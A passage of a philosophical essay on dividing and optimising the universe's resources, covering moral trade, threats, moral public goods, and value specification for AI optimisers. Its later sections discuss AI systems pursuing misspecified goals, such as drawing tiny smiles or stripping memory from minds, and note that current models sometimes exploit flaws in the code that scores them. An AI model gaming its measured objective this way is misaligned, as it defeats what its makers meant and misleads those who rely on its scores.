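Preservation could be either a goal or a rule. If the goal is to have as much untouched nature as possible, a preservationist should ask the genie to guard distant galaxies against other civilisations, which might mean filling space with patrols. If the rule is only that people from Earth shouldn't dismantle galaxies, a preservationist would leave the genie in its bottle. Agar's argument similarly gives a reason not to create certain beings, without ranking all the possible universes.

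People who want many kinds of minds, including kinds that nobody has yet imagined, are somewhere in between. They would start a process and let its inhabitants decide where it goes. They still have to set limits, because someone who welcomed every outcome equally couldn't object to a universe full of paperclips. The important difference from hedonium is that their first decision leaves more for later minds to decide.

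The commenter on *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area* who preferred art and diverse minds to hedonium also had a goal, and was open to trades that would increase bliss while barely compromising that goal. They objected that supporters of hedonium wanted nearly all of the universe.

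## Divide the universe among many values by agreement

People who want galaxies full of art don't have to persuade the supporters of hedonium if each side can have its own galaxies. On this view, nobody should impose a single split, whether it gives optimised minds 99.99% of the universe or nothing. People or groups would hold shares, which they could use as they liked or trade with each other. Baum and Owe's slices would let each group optimise its own part of the universe. Trade could improve on that, because a group may care very little about most of what it owns.

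### Trade between people who disagree about morality

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) is about trade that becomes possible because the parties' moral views differ. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and that Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without getting the other's in return, but both think the deal makes the world better.

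Trade can even help people with directly opposed aims. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. Similarly, two groups that each planned to use a thousand galaxies to thwart the other could agree to use them for something they both value.

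Every trade has a default, which is whatever happens if the parties don't agree. Ord points out that nobody will freely accept an outcome they consider worse than the default, however good it looks to an outsider. Bargaining between moral theories within one person's mind has no natural default, so Greaves had to assume one, a lottery. When groups bargain over the universe, the default might be equal shares, a war, or one winner who takes everything, and the deal they reach will depend on which it is.

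The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his side of the deal, and also that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contracts can discourage cheating, but they can't show what Paul would have done without the deal. Someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop. Similarly, a group could claim to want a galaxy it had no use for, so that it had something to sell.

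### Near stars for distant galaxies

Imagine two groups that each start with half of the Milky Way and half of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The settlers care only about what people can use within the next million years. A probe travelling at half the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years but would need five million to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. The maximisers want as many happy minds as possible and don't care where or when they live.

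Without a trade, each group gets half of what it wants. If the settlers swap their ten billion distant galaxies for the maximisers' half of the Milky Way, the settlers get practically everything they want, and the maximisers lose only one part in 20 billion.

Real settlers would probably care at least a little about distant galaxies. The maximisers are offering about 125 billion nearby stars for ten billion galaxies, so the settlers should accept if they value a distant galaxy less than about twelve nearby stars. It seems plausible that people in a hurry would.

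The trade is much harder if the maximisers start with only a millionth of everything, because they have only 250,000 nearby stars to offer. To get half of the distant galaxies, they would need settlers who valued a whole galaxy at less than 1/40,000 of one nearby star. The settlers would also already own nearly all of the Milky Way, so they might not care much about the last few stars. Unless the maximisers had something other than stars to offer, they could get most of the universe only from settlers who were almost completely indifferent to it.

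### What a minority can buy

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about small minorities. They suppose that only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million (about 8,000 today), come to understand what is best overall and want to spend most of their resources on it. They ask whether trade would still lead to a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best feasible future.

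They compare this minority to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. A minority that cared about digital minds could likewise pay everyone else to treat those minds well, as long as good treatment was cheap.

Groups in an advanced civilisation would still differ about which resources they wanted, where, how soon and at what risk. For instance, if nobody knew whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, a cautious group could sell its claim to a bolder one. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most of this bargaining to happen before people spread widely through space, so groups would trade claims and wouldn't have to ship anything between galaxies. They think superintelligent AI could find far more deals than people would and make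 contracts that nobody could break.

Two groups can also gain by using the same resources for both their aims. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they might create minds that are both blissful and wise. If those minds achieved 90% of the possible bliss and 90% of the possible wisdom, each group would get 90% of what it wanted, compared with 50% if they divided the resources equally.

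Trade achieves much less if both groups have linear values and care equally about all times. Each then wants as many galaxies as possible and has nothing it would readily give up. They could look for a compromise like the blissful sages, but if each group's ideal use of a galaxy is very specific, a mixture may be nearly worthless to both. Similar values can even make trade harder. Two people who want to fill the universe with the worship of different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

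Trade itself might cause this situation. The settlers sold all their distant galaxies. If everyone with easily satisfied wants did the same, people with linear values would end up owning nearly everything, and they have the least to gain from trading with each other.

Much would then depend on who those people were. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would make up 1% of those with linear values. Even if they all held the correct moral view, they might control only about 1% of the resources. Selfish people who became extremely wealthy could also have unlimited wants, such as more copies of themselves or more galaxies than a rival.

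### Threats

Both sides of a fair trade are glad it happened, but the victim of a threat is not. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice commits herself to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he refuses, she may hurt the animals, and if he gives in, she will spend the resources on things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob may think the world would be better if Alice had never existed.

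Carrying out even a few threats could do enormous damage. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats and use the other 99% as well as they can. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future achieves 99 − 1 = 98% of its possible value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the result is 99 − 100 = −1%, which is worse than an empty universe. Bad things might count for more because suffering matters more than happiness, or because it takes far fewer resources to create.

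Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be unwilling to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources by giving in to people who do. Existing laws against blackmail and duress don't cover every case. For example, Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if his sadness would upset her. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept a legal system strict enough to prevent all harmful threats, or that it would last. They also say they haven't studied threats in depth, and that other researchers publish little about them because discussing threats can make them more likely.

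The table shows how likely they think trade is to produce a mostly-great future under different moral views, with and without an upper limit on value.

| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If people can prevent threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good, bad counts about as much | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bad subtracted from good, bad counts much more | Unlikely | Likely |
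| Upper limit, good and bad counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bad counts about as much | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| No upper limit, bad counts much more | Unlikely | Doubtful |

The right-hand column seems too optimistic about views that count good and bad separately. On such a view, one badly used solar system could spoil the future, and preventing threats wouldn't prevent every accident or act of cruelty.

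Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if this means giving up a lot. They also recommend giving at least a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this could create a nearly ideal future by those views' standards while taking very little from anyone else. A human reserve would be one way to do this.

Arguments like these changed MacAskill's mind about how good the future is likely to be. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and after further analysis settled on 5% to 10%. These figures are his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation in the essay. They are also averages, so a 5% to 10% chance of the best future, and a nearly worthless one otherwise, would give the same figure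 as a guaranteed future 5% to 10% as good as the best.

### A million people with a galaxy each

People with linear values may be able to gain a great deal from each other after all. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by Tom Davidson, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, begins with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. An owner can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with "consensium", a made-up name for whatever everyone values, perhaps hedonium or flourishing civilisations. Each owner values a galaxy of their own copies 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and places almost no value on anyone else's copies.

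Let a galaxy of someone's own copies be worth 1 to that person. A galaxy of consensium is then worth 0.001 to everyone. If the owners act separately, each chooses copies and gets 1. If they all agree to make consensium, each gets

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

Everyone is a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though nobody cares very much about consensium. The agreement is worth making for any group of more than a thousand owners. By comparison, two owners with linear values who compromise between their separate aims can at best double what each gets.

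Consensium is a *moral public good*, something that many people want to exist for moral reasons and that satisfies all of them no matter who provides it. Milton Friedman described the problem of funding such goods in 1962, using poverty relief as his example. He would benefit equally from seeing poverty relieved whoever paid, so people might be willing to contribute only if they knew everyone else would.

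That gives each owner a reason to cheat, a situation economists call the free-rider problem. Someone who makes copies while the other 999,999 owners make consensium gets 1 + 999.999 = 1,000.999, slightly more than the 1,000 they would get by keeping the agreement. An owner who switches from consensium to copies gains 1 and loses 0.001, whatever the others do. If every owner follows this reasoning, nobody makes any consensium and they all end up with 1.

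Governments usually solve the free-rider problem with taxes. Forethought thinks moral public goods are most likely to get funding if many people share power and a government can tax them all to pay for the goods they vote for. Social pressure might work in communities of hundreds or thousands, but probably not among a million owners of galaxies. Advanced AI could make voluntary contracts easy to arrange and hard to break, but each person would still do best by staying out and letting others sign. A harbour can charge ships that benefit from its lighthouse, but people who value consensium benefit from its existence whether or not they pay. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued it and had no reason to pay.

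Another example from the same article compares different ways of sharing power. There are ten billion people and $100 trillion in total. Each person's satisfaction is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is the amount the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, *y* is the amount they spend on copies of themselves, and *g* is everyone's total spending on consensium. An extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 once a person has spent $400. Anyone acting alone will then spend the rest on copies. If all ten billion people act together, every extra dollar each of them gives brings ten billion dollars to consensium, which adds 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's satisfaction. That is twice as much as a dollar of copies adds, and more than a dollar of basics adds after the first $100.

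| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this example, people value copies five billion times as much as consensium, so an agreement among four billion of them would produce no consensium. The result also depends on how people respond to a bargain. Today, people who learn that a charity does far more good than they thought rarely give it much more of their income. If future people also set aside a fixed fraction for shared goods, coordination won't increase that fraction. If private wants have a limit, a single owner may fund more consensium than many owners would, because one person's wants are easier to fill than ten billion people's.

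People may also coordinate on the wrong thing. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as consensium would rather join a billion fellow nationals than ten billion people worldwide, as Forethought points out. Other groups might agree to punish wrongdoers too harshly, or to turn huge regions of space into nature preserves. Forethought gives the preserves no value, though Rolston presumably would value them. Shared goals would also let a blackmailer threaten the whole group at once.

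Taxation is in tension with the idea that nobody should impose a split. Voters could make a minority pay for things it considers worthless or, as Moorhouse and MacAskill fear, ban things that only the minority values. The government would also have to collect the tax early, because it might never catch a probe that had already left for another galaxy.

### Who owns what to begin with

Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so people would have to agree on starting shares before this trade could happen. If everyone alive today got an equal share, each person would have about two and a half of the 20 billion galaxies in Ord's estimate, or roughly a trillion stars. Equal shares would spread power widely. This would make it more likely that somebody with the right values has something to trade, and it would increase the gains from funding moral public goods.

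However, equal shares would require a rule about who gets one. If every new digital mind got a share, whichever group copied its minds fastest would soon own nearly everything, as with Shulman and Bostrom's basic income. Fixing the shares on a particular date would prevent this, but anyone created later would own only what earlier people chose to leave them.

Shares could instead be based on power. The strongest parties have little reason to sign an agreement that gives them less than they could take by force, so a division that ignored power might not last. But if only a few people have power, it is less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view. In the example above, the single owner spent nothing on consensium.

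Powerful parties might accept more equal terms if they bargain before they know who will come out ahead. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers such deals between major powers and notes that it is too late to make them once the outcome is known. Suppose two powers each have an even chance of winning everything. If value is logarithmic, as in the earlier illustration, a guaranteed half is worth about 99% as much as the whole universe, while the gamble is worth only 50% as much, so both should agree to share. If value is linear, the guaranteed half and the gamble are worth the same, and the main reason to agree is to avoid a fight.

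Early bargaining would also affect what people ask for. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people now might settle for goods they will soon have enough of, but once very rich they will want more of whatever never satisfies them. People today don't know what they would want after long reflection, so they may find it easier to agree on a fair procedure.

According to Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, many such deals won't be possible by default. If governments hand out future resources instead of auctioning them, most future wealth will arrive as a windfall, and contracts that promise away a windfall are hard to enforce. Advanced AI might help by acting as a judge that both sides trust. Auctions would avoid the windfall but favour people who are already rich.

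Future beings can't take part in these negotiations. When the settlers traded ten billion galaxies for stars they could use soon, they also gave up those galaxies on behalf of their descendants, who might have wanted them badly. People could hold some galaxies in trust for later generations or sell only temporary rights. Either would put future beings in a better position, but would make the trade less attractive to maximisers who want to plan for billions of years.

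### The cosmic host

Other civilisations may have claims on these galaxies too. Bostrom thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", his name for whoever dominates at the largest scale, partly because astronomical evidence suggests the universe may be infinite or immensely large. The host might consist of civilisations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god.

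Bostrom thinks that if these beings have norms, people on Earth may have moral and practical reasons to follow them. He compares humanity to a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment on a train. If all the others have asked to keep the window open, the passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if strong enough to close it.

The host's norms might include a rule for how much influence each civilisation should have. Bostrom suggests one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, or extra votes for older or more powerful civilisations. With one vote per civilisation, humanity would count as much as a society with a trillion times its population, but with one vote per person it would hardly count. Bostrom argues that people shouldn't choose whichever rule seems fairest to them and insist on it.

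He thinks the norms might let each civilisation use some of the resources it controls for its own purposes. He also thinks humans would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred, so even a small allowance could suit us well. A human reserve could fit within such an allowance. It is less clear that people from Earth would be entitled to optimise all the other galaxies according to their own values.

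Most members of the host may be too far away ever to meet us. Bostrom suggests that they could still influence us, and each other, by predicting what others will do and acting accordingly. Forethought discusses a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If I choose to make consensium, that is evidence that similar minds elsewhere will too. I value their consensium but not their copies of themselves, so choosing consensium looks far better than it would if I were alone. Forethought suggests that each dollar I move from copies to consensium could correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars of consensium across all these worlds. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund it, and free riding would have no advantage, because it would be evidence that the others were free riding too. But this works only for people who think they should base their choices on what those choices indicate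 about others they can't affect, which is a disputed position in decision theory.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* questions whether aliens would be rational. It also objects that Bostrom's idea relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would think alike. Without better evidence on these points, nobody can work out what share the host would allow us. Bostrom mentions that people could keep resources available until they learn more, but says this would satisfy the host only if the later, better-informed civilisation were still willing to follow the host's norms.

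## Whether anyone can say what should be optimised

A group that has traded for a billion distant galaxies still has to tell its machines what to make there. Researchers call this problem *value specification*, which means stating a goal for an AI so that pursuing it to the limit yields what its makers meant. The word "hedonium" makes the problem seem easier than it is, because it describes the result some people want without explaining how to build it.

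### What "maximise pleasure" leaves open

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI with this goal might turn matter into computers, use them to run minds in a state of euphoria, and then look for ways to use less computation. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuits, leaving out memory, perception and language, or simulate those circuits coarsely, ignoring the finer workings of the neurons. It might also store and reuse the results of common calculations, or let many minds share most of the same machinery.

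Each saving is harmless if the pleasure survives it, but the AI would use its own definition of pleasure to judge whether it has. If looking up stored results produces no experience and the definition doesn't account for this, the AI will use lookup tables wherever they use fewer resources. It could eventually fill the universe with tables that produce no pleasure.

To avoid this, someone needs to know which physical processes are conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that silicon could be. He imagines surgeons replacing a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Halfway through, the man still reports seeing bright red. If his experience had faded to a murky pink, he couldn't notice, because his brain works just as it did before. Chalmers thinks it implausible that experience could fade unnoticed like this, so he concludes that the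 finished silicon brain probably has the same experiences as the original. In John Searle's version of the operation, the patient goes blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object.

*Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) raises another possibility against Chalmers, that the amount of experience might fall while its quality stayed the same. The patient would notice nothing, since red would look as red as ever, but there would be less of the experience. This weakens one argument that silicon brains have experiences, though it doesn't show that they lack them. It also means that nobody could inspect an optimised region by asking its inhabitants how they feel, and hedonium without language couldn't answer anyway.

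### Whether copies count

The most efficient way to fill a galaxy with pleasure is presumably to find one very good pattern and repeat it, but this works only if each copy adds to the total. Bostrom asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or share one, which he calls Unification. With 10²⁵ minds around each of 10²² stars, an optimised universe that repeated a single pattern would hold 10⁴⁷ minds' worth of pleasure if Duplication is true, but only one mind's worth if Unification is true.

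Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that two brains in the same state produce two experiences, against Unification, the view that they produce only one. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, which is hard to believe. If the universe is also infinite, every possible state of a human brain probably already exists somewhere, so nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure. Unification also implies that a person's brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has been in, and stop at 10:34.

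His other argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some astronomers will by chance misread it as 3.1, but they will be rare. If identical experiences merged into one, there would be as many misreadings as correct readings, and seeing 2.7 would no longer be evidence of the true temperature.

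Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, which a surgeon swaps piece by piece. If you are one of these brains, there is no moment at which you move, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, however one describes the swap.

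Bostrom's argument seems stronger, and an optimiser that still had doubts could hedge by making each mind's pleasure slightly different, since different experiences count separately even under Unification. In principle, 157 yes-or-no differences are enough to tell 10⁴⁷ minds apart. The differences would have to change how each mind felt, so a serial number that the mind never noticed wouldn't help.

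Duplication also has a problem. Bostrom imagines a computer built from copper wire that runs a conscious mind. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and through every component. This creates two computers running the same program, because each half could respond differently if it received different inputs. Duplication then implies that there are two minds, even though the amount of copper has not changed.

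An engineer who builds a few conscious machines can ignore this oddity, but an AI told to maximise pleasure would have a reason to slice every wire into as many insulated strands as physics allows. It is unclear whether this would multiply the happiness or only the number of circuits, and the answer could change the whole region's value many times over.

Counting minds gets harder still when the components are unreliable. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time and, by luck, the whole program runs correctly. Bostrom doubts that the experience vanishes below some sharp level of reliability. He suggests that the amount of experience falls gradually, so a machine might contain, say, 0.85 of a mind. If the AI's definition rounded that up to 1, the AI would gain by using the least reliable parts that still gave a count of 1.

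### How big a mind should be, and how fast it should run

One question behind the claim that digital minds could benefit more than humans was whether tiny or giant minds make the best use of resources. An AI that has to build something must answer this question with a number. Suppose that a mind with *r* times the resources of a human brain has *r*ᵃ times the well-being. Dividing a fixed stock of resources into minds of that size then gives a total well-being proportional to *r*ᵃ⁻¹. The table shows this total for three values of *a*, with the total for human-sized minds set to 1.

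| Value of *a* | Minds a billionth of human size | Human-sized minds | Minds a billion times human size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 1 | 7.9 |

An AI that assumed *a* was 0.9 when it was really 1.1 would build the tiny minds and get less than 2% of the value the giant ones would have produced. Nobody knows how to measure *a*, or whether well-being follows this kind of curve. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the best arrangement of matter might be the size of a planet and last for an epoch, or it might be a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

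Small minds carry an extra danger, because a mind can presumably be too simple to feel anything. If smaller is better, the AI will build minds as close to that threshold as possible. If it underestimated the threshold even slightly, the entire region would be left without experience. People choosing at random would be less likely to make this mistake than an AI searching for the most efficient design.

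Another difficulty is how to measure the length of a pleasure. Mogensen, in *Welfare and felt duration*, observes that a minute sometimes feels much longer than a minute, and that digital people might experience time very differently from humans. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* leaves open whether to use clock time or how long the pleasure feels.

Suppose that each step of a mind's thinking uses the same energy at any speed, and that how long an experience feels depends on the number of steps. Slowing the mind down then gains nothing if felt time is what matters, but if clock time is what matters, the AI should run every blissful mind as slowly as it can, perhaps stretching what feels like one second of joy over a million years.

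The AI would also need to compare how good different pleasures are. Mathers's doubts about whether one being's pleasure can be more intense than another's apply here too, as does the suggestion of building up from a copied human brain in small steps. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda adds the possibility that consciousness comes in degrees, in which case intensity alone might not determine how much an experience matters.

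The best experiences may be far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Taken literally, that would make those seconds tens of millions of times as good as ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't take it literally, and people's memories are a poor way to compare the intensity of two experiences. But if the range is anything like this wide, an AI that filled the universe with minds whose experiences were merely delightful would miss nearly all the available pleasure.

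Even a correct measure of pleasure wouldn't settle how to add it up. A total utilitarian can sum the pleasure of minds that live for one second each, and would consider hedonium made of such minds the best possible universe. But on one of the views Tännsjö rejects, lives below some level of well-being make the world worse, and a one-second life might well fall below that level, however blissful. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future of happy but very short-lived beings could then have negative value, which would make it worse than an empty universe.

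### Why small mistakes become large ones

Baum and Owe's universe of smiley faces is a simple case of the same problem. Suppose nobody can define happiness, so engineers train an AI to recognise it from pictures of happy people, most of whom are smiling. While the AI has little power, its best way to produce smiles may be to tell jokes or cure diseases. Once it can rearrange matter, the easiest way is to make tiny drawings of smiles. Its score keeps rising but no longer measures happiness.

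Smiling is a good sign of happiness among humans, so the engineers' choice may not have been obviously stupid. Smiles stop being a good sign only when something very capable starts producing them for their own sake.

Reasonable theories of well-being can also conflict. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that theories based on pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods have similar practical implications today, because money, health and education help people on all of them. But an advanced civilisation could design minds whose lives go extremely well on one theory and terribly on another. It might build "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no autonomy and never grow, or minds whose preferences are all satisfied but who feel very little.

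An optimiser may leave something out even if including it would take few resources. If 90% of the resources used to run a mind went to producing pleasure and 10% to memory and friendship, an AI could run about 11% more minds by dropping memory and friendship. Someone who cared mainly about pleasure but had a few doubts would probably keep them, since 11% is a small gain for the risk of removing something important. An AI whose goal includes only pleasure has no such doubts and would drop them from every mind it made.

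### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise excellent future. They treat the value of the future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, so the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.021.

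Adding factors makes this worse. The table below starts with a civilisation that scores 0.9 on everything and then lowers one score to 0.1.

| Number of factors | Value if every score is 0.9 | Value if one score falls to 0.1 | Average score after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.066 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.86 |

In the bottom row, a civilisation with an average score of 0.86 achieves 1.4% of what was possible. Even without the one bad score, it would have achieved only 12%.

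Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider random scores. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody picks a civilisation's qualities at random. They also depend mostly on multiplying the five scores. If the value of the future were the average of the scores instead, a typical future would be worth about 0.5. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since without consciousness there would be no happiness to count. It is less convincing for diversity. A galaxy of happy clones may be disappointing, but most people wouldn't think it as worthless as a galaxy of rocks, and neither Baum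 nor Owe would give up much well-being for variety.

So the model supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from its numbers. An optimiser that gets any of a few things wrong loses everything, while a mistake about any of many others would lose only part of the value. But people disagree about which things belong in which group.

### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile because it has many parts, and leaving out a single important one could make the future almost worthless, even if an AI got the others right. If an AI's values left out boredom, for instance, it might discover the best possible experience and replay it for ever. An AI that didn't value conscious experience might fill the universe with machines that make brilliant discoveries while nobody is there to enjoy them.

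This claim is stronger than the one in the random model, because an optimiser doesn't set a factor missing from its goal at random. If conscious experience uses energy and the goal doesn't mention it, the AI has a reason to remove it, so the score on that factor would probably end up near 0 rather than at a random point between 0 and 1.

The argument is weaker against an AI that could get most of what it wanted from a small part of the universe. One that wanted at least a single paperclip would leave almost everything alone. So might one that could get 99% of what it wanted from a single galaxy, if it also gave some weight to what people wanted. The usual examples also assume a large mistake in the AI's goals, since paperclips have nothing to do with human values. It's much less clear what would happen if an AI cared about honesty and kindness but had a slightly odd idea of each.

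How bad a mistake is also depends on who is judging. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering needn't regret a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. A strict hedonist would welcome a universe in which the best experience was replayed for ever, and would deny that anything was missing.

These options do little to help supporters of an optimised region. An AI that doesn't try too hard wouldn't produce the most value physics allows, and people whose values are easily satisfied have little use for billions of galaxies. The proposals that would use most of the universe also most need an exact goal. A human reserve would limit the loss from a wrong goal, provided the AI respected the boundary.

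Current AI systems give some evidence that a machine can be very capable and still pursue the goal its makers measure instead of the one they meant. Models set to solve programming problems sometimes exploit a flaw in the code that scores them instead of solving the problem. These cases can't show what goals a far more capable AI would have. People can recognise this kind of cheating when they find it, but nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine that is supposed to be blissful feels anything.

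### Letting the AI work out the goal

If nobody can write down the right goal, people could instead tell the AI how to find it. Yudkowsky proposes *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown further together. It would work out how each person's wishes would develop under those conditions, and act where the results agreed. The AI's makers would only have to describe the kind of thinking that could settle questions such as whether copies count or how large a mind should be, without knowing the answers themselves.

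In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares this with the two other indirect goals that led him to his Milky Way compromise. *Moral rightness* is the goal of doing whatever is morally right. *Moral permissibility* is the goal of doing whichever of the morally permissible actions people's extrapolated volition would prefer.

Extrapolated volition leaves room for moral progress, and it gives rival groups less reason to fight over who programs the AI. But someone has to decide whose wishes to include, how far to extrapolate them and how much agreement is enough. Telling the AI to do what is morally right avoids those decisions, and would also protect against the possibility that people's wishes are still bad after extrapolation. But this relies on there being moral truths for the AI to find, and following them might lead to something people would hate.

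The table shows how the three goals would turn out under different assumptions about morality.

| What turns out to be true | Extrapolated volition | Moral rightness | Moral permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People must produce the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering | Whatever people would want | Hedonium everywhere | Hedonium everywhere |
| Morality is a short list of prohibitions | Whatever people would want, even if it is prohibited | Anything that isn't prohibited | What people would want within the prohibitions |
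| There are no moral truths | Whatever people would want | No answer | No clear answer |

For the last row, Bostrom suggests that if the AI found that talk of moral rightness rested on a mistake, it could follow extrapolated volition instead or shut itself down. In the top row, a human reserve would survive only if the AI followed extrapolated volition and people still wanted the reserve after thinking it over.

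All three goals still have to be specified, because the AI could misunderstand "morally right" or "if they knew more" just as it could misunderstand "pleasure". For example, if it used people's answers to questions to estimate what they would want, it might ask in ways that produced convenient answers. The advantage of an indirect goal is that a good enough method can correct its designers' mistakes about ethics, though their mistakes about the method itself are harder for it to correct.

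### Which idealised person to ask

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* examines the idea that people should value whatever an idealised version of themselves would value. His central objection is that there may be many such versions, and they may disagree. For example, one version might have met the arguments in a different order from another, or spent a thousand years thinking alone instead of with friends.

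A person could ask an idealised self to choose among them, but would first have to decide which idealised self to ask. The versions that know the most might also be so vast and strange that the person would have little reason to trust them. Carlsmith thinks at some point people have to decide what to value, and can't just discover it.

The method used to extrapolate a person's values may not matter much for ordinary decisions, since most idealised selves would presumably agree that torture is bad, but it matters a great deal for an optimised region. If one method leads to hedonium and another to forests, whoever picks the method also decides what fills the galaxies. The AI could be limited to acting where every reasonable method agrees, but it might then do very little with the stars. The problem would be smaller if people's values converged after enough thought, but whether they would is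 a separate question.

### Who counts, and who can rig the count

Extrapolated volition also has to combine the wishes of different people. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must decide who counts (*standing*), how to find out what each of them values (*measurement*) and how to merge the results (*aggregation*), because society has no single combined view for an AI to find. Designers can't leave these decisions to society, because there is no agreed way to tell what society wants until the decisions are made. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik find in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on giving AI human values also tends to combine different people's values, often without making this explicit.

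Those decisions would be hard even if everyone were honest. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines how people could rig the result. Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people in ways that favour one side, as politicians do when they redraw electoral districts.

Outsiders could also manipulate whose values the AI follows. Baum imagines two countries, one of which spends its money on AI and the other on weapons. The first builds an AI that follows the combined values of all living humans. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI adopts the values of the survivors. This is consistent with the AI's rule, which counts only the living. Baum notes that an attacker might also misjudge the consequences, as governments that planned for nuclear war did before anyone had discovered nuclear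 winter.

According to Baum, Indigenous peoples tend to give more weight than others to nonhumans and future generations. They would probably be a much larger share of humanity if they had not suffered genocides. An AI that combined the values of everyone alive today would therefore give less weight to views that favour preserving living worlds than it otherwise would have.

If AI systems had standing, it would be easier to create supporters than to kill opponents. Anyone with enough hardware could copy an AI that shared their values, and a little over eight billion copies would outnumber humanity. A single star could run 10²⁵ human-like minds, so one rival with a Dyson swarm could outvote humanity on what to do with the rest of the universe.

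Counting only those who were alive on some past date would remove the reward for killing people or copying minds afterwards, but it would keep the effects of every earlier massacre. Extrapolation offers some protection against propaganda, since people who knew more would presumably see how others had misled them, but it doesn't help people who are missing from the count.

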